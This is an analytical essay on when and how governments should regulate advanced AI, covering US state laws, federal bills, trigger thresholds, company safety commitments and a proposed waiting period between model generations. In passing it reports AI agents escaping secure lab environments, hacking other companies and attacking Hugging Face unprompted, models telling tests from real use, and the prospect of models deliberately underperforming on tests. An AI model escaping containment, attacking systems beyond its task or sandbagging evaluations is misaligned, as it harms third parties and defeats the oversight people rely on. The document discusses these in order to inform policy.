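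That total exaggerates the burden on developers of advanced models, because most of the bills concern other matters, such as chatbots for children or software for hiring. The laws on advanced models are fairly similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. A company can probably use much of the same paperwork in all three states, though only Illinois's law would make it pay for an audit.

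### Congress and the White House

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The ban, which supporters presented as a way to avoid premature regulation, would have been a long commitment made on little evidence. It would have restricted the states until 2035, whatever AI became able to do. A two-year ban would have been easier to defend as a way of waiting for information.

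President Donald Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, with an executive order. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled while the states went ahead. Governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped several broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, so state legislators proposed narrower ones.

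Congress still had not passed a general AI safety law by early December 2026, though it had bills before it both to tighten and to loosen regulation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing before companies release advanced models, while Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want the strictest measure, a ban on superintelligent AI. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

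Without a law, the federal government has improvised. It told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities, then asked OpenAI to give only selected partners early access to GPT-5.6 while officials assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House later announced a framework for testing advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

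Case-by-case requests are quick, and officials can drop them as soon as a danger passes. But a company can't plan for a test it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat rival companies equally. Congress avoided writing a bad law too early, but the executive branch restricted products anyway, with less public scrutiny than a law would have had.

### The case for waiting longer

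Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in an October 2026 post quoted by EconoTimes that governments can leave AI lightly regulated for now because they will probably regulate it too heavily later. He wrote that overregulation "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He gave no data for this and did not say how much regulation would be too much.

Cowen's argument assumes that rules are hard to remove. They often are, but US health officials relaxed the gene-splicing guidelines within a few years, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect. Regulating too little now also doesn't offset regulating too much later if the main danger comes early. If a town has no flood wall for ten years and then has one twice as high as necessary for the next ten, the wall is the right height on average, but the town may flood in the first ten years.

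John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, made a related argument in a 2024 essay. People have rarely foreseen the social effects of new technologies, so he thinks governments should deal with harms as they appear instead of trying to prevent them all in advance. His argument includes the first half of Collingridge's dilemma but leaves out the second, that technologies are hard to change once they are widely used. His approach works well when early harms are small and governments can still change the technology after seeing them.

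Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goals speculative, meaning that more research might show it to be zero. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact.

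They also reject the usual way of weighing such risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. If they are right, a government can't simply put a hazard rate for AI into a formula like the one for the flood wall. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell reads them as arguing that safety laws written now would aim at the wrong targets.

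Narayanan and Kapoor do support some early rules. They favour transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, because these help whether or not AI becomes extremely dangerous. Those are the main provisions of SB 53. They object to licences, bans on downloadable models and other limits on who may build or release powerful AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses encryption as a warning. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the controls had lasted, they might have done great harm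 to a useful technology to hinder a few criminals.

They also argue that limits on AI would gain little time, because competitors match the best models within months. They would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make custom DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

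Resilience has the same weakness as the pandemic stockpiles, because somebody has to keep paying for it in years without a crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in it and that the US government is poor at it. Delaying a model's release by a few months could also help if software companies used the time to fix flaws before attackers got the same model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders this kind of head start.

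The incidents of 2026 fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument less well. Hiscott and colleagues report that in July, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on AI companies punish toolmakers for what criminals do with their tools, but here the companies' own systems carried out the attacks. They also argue in their original essay that an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it power to do serious damage, but these agents did damage while they were still inside the companies that made them.

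### The case that the rules are already late

Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to favour waiting, at least for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. He argues that detailed laws would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including those in California, New York and Illinois, hoping they would provide evidence for better-targeted rules later.

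Amodei now thinks the evidence has arrived. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws raised fears for banks and public infrastructure. He worries that governments' first steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He wants qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

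Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It can afford compulsory tests more easily than smaller rivals can, and Amodei promotes its product when he calls it strategically important. But the rules would also restrict Anthropic's own releases, and its agents were among those that broke into other companies the following month. The case for stricter rules does not depend on Amodei's word, because the state of California and the Carnegie report also cite documented incidents.

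Amodei still wants governments to wait before adopting the strictest measures, which he would reserve for systems that threaten humanity as a whole. He would regulate each danger once its form is clear and prepare to respond faster to the next. By his own account, this approach left governments about a year behind on hacking, a delay society could bear, but it would be a poor plan for a danger from which society could not recover.

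The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should step in before companies build dangerous systems. Testing a finished model may come too late, because thieves could steal it or it could behave well only when it detects a test. The first concern looks more plausible after July 2026, when the trouble came from systems inside the laboratories. Bengio and colleagues' finding that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use supports the second. But the centre wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to develop, which requires the early knowledge that Collingridge thought people lack.

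How late the rules are depends partly on how long they take to write. The EU's first high-risk rules will apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. At that speed, California could limit recursive self-improvement from January 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the limit would come after the event it was meant to control. If Toby Ord's median date of 2038 is closer to the truth, California would have time to pass a law, see how it worked and revise it several times.

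AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, has asked Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use the powers he already has. California can also put a law into effect immediately if two-thirds of each house vote for it. These routes would shorten the lead time, but legislators would have less time to find mistakes before the rules applied.

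## What should trigger action

A legislature can also shorten the lead time by passing a law before anyone needs it and having it take effect only when a stated condition is met. A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a spending decision or a rule. A promise or law that depends on a trigger is an *if-then commitment*. If lawmakers choose the condition well, they don't have to predict the year the danger will arrive.

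A good trigger for action is easy to observe, hard to game, early enough to act on, and seldom false. Suppose a town puts up flood barriers when a gauge upstream reads three metres. Anyone can read the gauge, and faking the reading is hard. High water takes two days to travel from the gauge to the town, and the crew needs only one day to set up the barriers. The river rarely reaches three metres without flooding the town. Lowering the mark to two metres would give the town more warning, but the crew would then often put up the barriers when no flood followed.

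### How sure to be before acting

Officials rarely know for certain that a danger is real when they have to act. Let p be the probability that it is. C is the cost of a false alarm, and L is the loss from a miss, meaning how much worse off people are if the danger is real and officials did nothing. Acting costs (1 − p)C on average in false alarms, while doing nothing costs pL on average in misses. Officials should therefore act when

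p > C / (C + L)

Decision-makers should act once the probability of the danger passes 5% if a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and once it passes 50% if the two would be equally bad. Anyone who wants to wait until a danger is more likely than not is therefore assuming that a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

If officials act at a 5% probability, as many as 19 out of 20 alarms may be false, even though each decision was correct. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false, which makes sense if a missed tornado does at least three times as much harm as an unnecessary warning. But false alarms can also damage officials' credibility. If that damage is as large as the direct cost, C doubles and the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%.

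L includes only the harm the measure would prevent. If a measure would prevent a tenth of the loss in the first example, L is 1.9 times C, and officials should wait until the probability reaches about 34%. A weak measure can still be worth taking early if C is small.

The formula compares acting now with never acting. If officials can safely wait for better evidence, they should require a higher probability, as the town did when it could survey its river. The formula also helps little with the most extreme dangers. If human extinction counts as a million times worse than a false alarm, officials should act at a probability of one in a million, but nobody can tell a probability that small from zero.

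### Allowing for lead time

A trigger also has to come early enough for the measure to take effect before the danger arrives. If a rule takes 18 months to work and AI's measured ability doubles every 4 months, that ability will double four and a half times before the rule works. The trigger must therefore be set at about 1/23 of the dangerous level, since 2^4.5 is about 23.

For example, if models became dangerous once they could do a month of human work, or about 160 hours, the trigger would have to be set at about 7 hours on METR's time horizon measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR lists Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 12 hours, which is already past that trigger.

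The margin depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but estimates about 129 days (likely range 104 to 158) for the period since 2023. The last column is calculated for a rule that takes 18 months to work.

| Estimate | Doubling time, in days | How many times below the danger level the trigger must be |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 196 | 7 |
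| Since 2023, slowest likely | 158 | 11 |
| Since 2023, best estimate | 129 | 19 |
| Since 2023, fastest likely | 104 | 39 |

Errors in measuring ability can be as large as the whole margin. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. The benchmark figures are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the in-house data are the better guide to danger, a trigger based on benchmarks would fire about 20 months too early.

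Trends can also change after lawmakers have set a trigger. The *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text after the first stage of training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A margin that would have lasted 18 months at the old rate would last about two and a half months at the new one.

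Shortening the lead time makes these errors less harmful. If AI's capability doubles every four months and a rule takes three months to work instead of 18, AI becomes only 1.7 times as capable in the meantime. But no trigger can make up for the time it takes to write a law from scratch. The EU's AI Act will have taken about seven years from proposal to full effect, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). At the same doubling rate, a trigger seven years ahead of the danger would have to be set at about one two-millionth of the dangerous level of capability. Lawmakers would need to write the rule, choose the agency and train its staff beforehand, so that only the last steps remain when the trigger is reached.

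For some dangers, even a delay of a few months may be too long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking ability. If the trigger for action is a closed model becoming dangerous, officials have about half a year to act before criminals can download a similar model.

### Compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* is a trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the American states' laws on advanced models use 10^26. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing it will use, so a compute threshold can take effect before the model exists. It also doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests.

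Regulators expected companies to keep using more computing. By April 2025, about 30 public models had probably passed the EU's threshold, and two had passed the states'. Computing for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so most new ones would probably exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2026.

But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. He was responding to similar data from OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another reader replied that Anthropic's largest models probably still exceed 10^26.

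Anthropic is therefore probably still subject to California's law, whose main duties apply to any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold. But a company that used the same efficient methods to match Anthropic's smaller models, and never trained a larger one, would not be covered at all.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only about 10^25 in 2026. Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but it would also cover more and more harmless models.

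The EU's compute threshold has held up better because it is lower and officials can correct its errors. A company can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the European Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which models to examine first, but a poor one for deciding which to restrict.

### Capability thresholds and company promises

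A *capability threshold* triggers action when an AI model shows a specified ability in tests, so it doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper. AI companies have used such thresholds since September 2023, when Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards didn't keep up with the risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

The first important thresholds concerned biological weapons and led Anthropic and OpenAI to add stricter protections in 2025. Judging by the later laboratory trial with novices, the companies may have acted somewhat early. Acting when they did was still reasonable, because the protections were a small burden compared with an epidemic.

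The companies have been less willing to keep their more demanding promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to unilaterally stop training if its protections fell behind. Both companies feared that stopping alone would mainly help less careful rivals. That fear was reasonable, but it was equally reasonable in 2023, and a commitment is of little use if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep.

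In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new kind of if-then commitment. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Pretraining loss can miss large improvements, because companies make models much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan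 thinks may bring safety problems of its own.

Kaplan would instead combine three measures: test results for the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI. An index that combines many benchmarks is also harder to game than a single test. But it is hard for tests to keep up with the models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for the skills most useful in AI research.

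Results also depend on which skills testers choose. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models were much better at coding, where a computer can check the answer. A trigger for automated AI research that relied only on coding tests would therefore fire too early.

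Some of the most relevant measures are visible only inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A trigger set at 5% would have given at most six months' warning of the August level.

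Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so outsiders would need to check it before lawmakers base a law on it. Anthropic has given METR the access needed to check it but can redact what METR publishes, and a regulator can't rely on a trigger if the company can withhold the measurement.

### Incidents, review dates and emergency powers

An incident can trigger action without anyone measuring AI's abilities. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei names this attack as one of two reasons he began calling for slower development. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

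An incident is harder to dismiss than a forecast, but it may come too late to be useful. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. If Amodei was right, the incident left less time than most legislatures need to pass a law and put it into effect.

Whether a trigger based on harm fires also depends on which harms people count. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that US adults were no more likely to experience a cyber incident than when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. A trigger based on harm to the public would therefore not have fired, even though AI agents had already broken into several companies. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), Burcu Esmer and Bugra Ozel argue for a standard system to track AI's harms, with independent checks. This would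 make incidents a more reliable trigger, but action would still have to wait until an incident happened.

A fixed review date works even when nobody knows what to measure. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A review date ensures that somebody looks at the evidence again, but it doesn't determine what they decide. Anthropic set this date itself and will judge its own progress.

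Emergency powers let officials respond to dangers for which no one had set a trigger. Since 2 August 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide sales or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Officials still need enough staff to use these powers well. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Broad powers also make it harder for companies to predict what officials will allow, as has happened with the White House's case-by-case requests.

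### Leicht's objections to conditional laws

Anton Leicht, who thinks AI safety advocates asked for too much too soon, argued in *A Moving Target* (July 2025) that if-then laws look elegant in theory but work poorly in practice.

Leicht's main objection is that nobody can measure AI well enough. If a law leaves the decision to an expert panel, companies can't predict when it will apply. If the law names a particular test, companies can game it. They might train a model to do well on the test or, worse, to do badly on purpose so that the law never takes effect.

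He also argues that neither early nor late signs of danger are reliable. Large chip purchases show that companies expect to need computing power, but not what they will use it for. Nobody could have predicted from such purchases that models would improve by reasoning longer before answering. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to interpret, but a new method could make AI much more capable before those effects appear.

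Leicht's last objection is that voters reward legislators for solving a problem they can see, and an if-then law may do nothing for years. Such laws might pass while few people care about AI, but they become less attractive to politicians as public interest grows.

The measurement problem is serious, and the events of 2026 have made it look worse. Yet officials who act without a trigger also have to judge how dangerous AI is, usually with less preparation. Lawmakers can reduce gaming by setting several conditions, any one of which triggers the rule. A company that advertises its model as the best in the world would also struggle to persuade a regulator that the model is weak, though it could still hide abilities that customers don't pay for.

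The panel could also be less vague than Leicht fears. For example, a law could require an inspection whenever a model passed any of three tests, and let the panel cancel the inspection only if it published its reasons. Companies would then know in advance what would happen if the panel did nothing.

Legislators sometimes pass laws that have no effect for years. Thirteen American states passed abortion bans that would take effect only if the Supreme Court allowed them. It did so in 2022, 15 years or more after some of the bans were passed. Their sponsors could take credit at once because many voters cared about the issue and understood the condition. But a court ruling is far easier to recognise than a dangerous level of AI, so an AI law would need an unusually clear trigger to win similar support.

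In a later addendum, Leicht answers critics who think modest proposals attract more support. He accepts that this is true of some politicians, but thinks those willing to lead a campaign want a solution that matches the size of the problem. He still favored some government action. He opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported transparency rules, partly because those rules help officials see how the technology is changing.

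### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei thinks the 2023 demand for a pause came too early. Models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to study the problem, so researchers would have learned little from a pause. By September 2026 he had concluded that they could learn a great deal from the models then available, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving outside evaluators much the same access to AI companies as employees have, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments.

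*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would include risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, as well as a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. A company that trained a model significantly more capable than its previous ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successors. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

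Under this plan, each new generation of more capable models triggers a wait when it arrives, so nobody has to forecast when AI will become dangerous. If new generations arrive faster, the waits come more often. Unlike the cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of a speed limit, however, the wait does not change with the evidence unless the agency decides to lengthen it.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for other work and continue the research with older models.

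The results columns show estimates of how much time these waits would gain. The first two come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait after each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work | Delay before superintelligence |
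|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both groups used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

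Even the longer wait would therefore gain only about a third of the first year Amodei hopes for. But a shorter wait has smaller downsides, and companies could start with it and learn how to enforce it. Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment partly for this reason.

### Objections on cost and on who decides

Critics disagree about how much delay is justified. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude absurdly short. If six more generations led to an AI that nobody could stop, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its rivals do, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down unconditionally.

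The Straits Times links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law would reduce this risk by applying to every company in the country, but it would not bind foreign rivals. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

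Lifland thinks making AI safe will probably take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. This would give up far more than Amodei's plan if AI proved easy to control, but Amodei's short wait would achieve little if Lifland is right. The two men disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, which is also the least certain number in Gan's model.

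Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without better protections. Officials would have to measure computing power, which is hard, but they would not have to judge whether a company's safety case was convincing. As the Claude figures show, though, the cap would have to fall over time as researchers learned to get the same results with less computing power.

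A company could also get around the waiting period by releasing one large improvement as ten small ones, none "significantly" better than the last, or by starting to use a model for research shortly before declaring its training finished. Under the 14-day version, Anthropic decides when the two weeks begin and which work counts as capabilities research.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of politics and technology, objects to letting the industry make such decisions at all. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those officials because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and could earn far more by working for it, may hesitate to criticise it. Karpf compares them to the auditors who failed to stop the fraud at the energy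 company Enron.

Others doubt Amodei's motives. Anthropic made an earlier call for a slowdown in June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and sceptics saw it as business strategy, according to Scientific American. But employees across the industry have also asked for a slower pace. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 people at American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

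Amodei's November proposal answers part of Karpf's objection, because it would require outside evaluators and let the government block dangerous models. It would also leave companies liable for harm even when they complied with the law, and allow states to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these last two provisions, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low.

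Some of this already exists in Europe, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, after Amodei's first essay. The Commission, unlike METR, can demand access to a model without the company's consent. But it can't impose a standard waiting period between model generations. To enforce one, a regulator would need to know when each model finished training and what the company then used it for, so it would need continuous access to the company's records.
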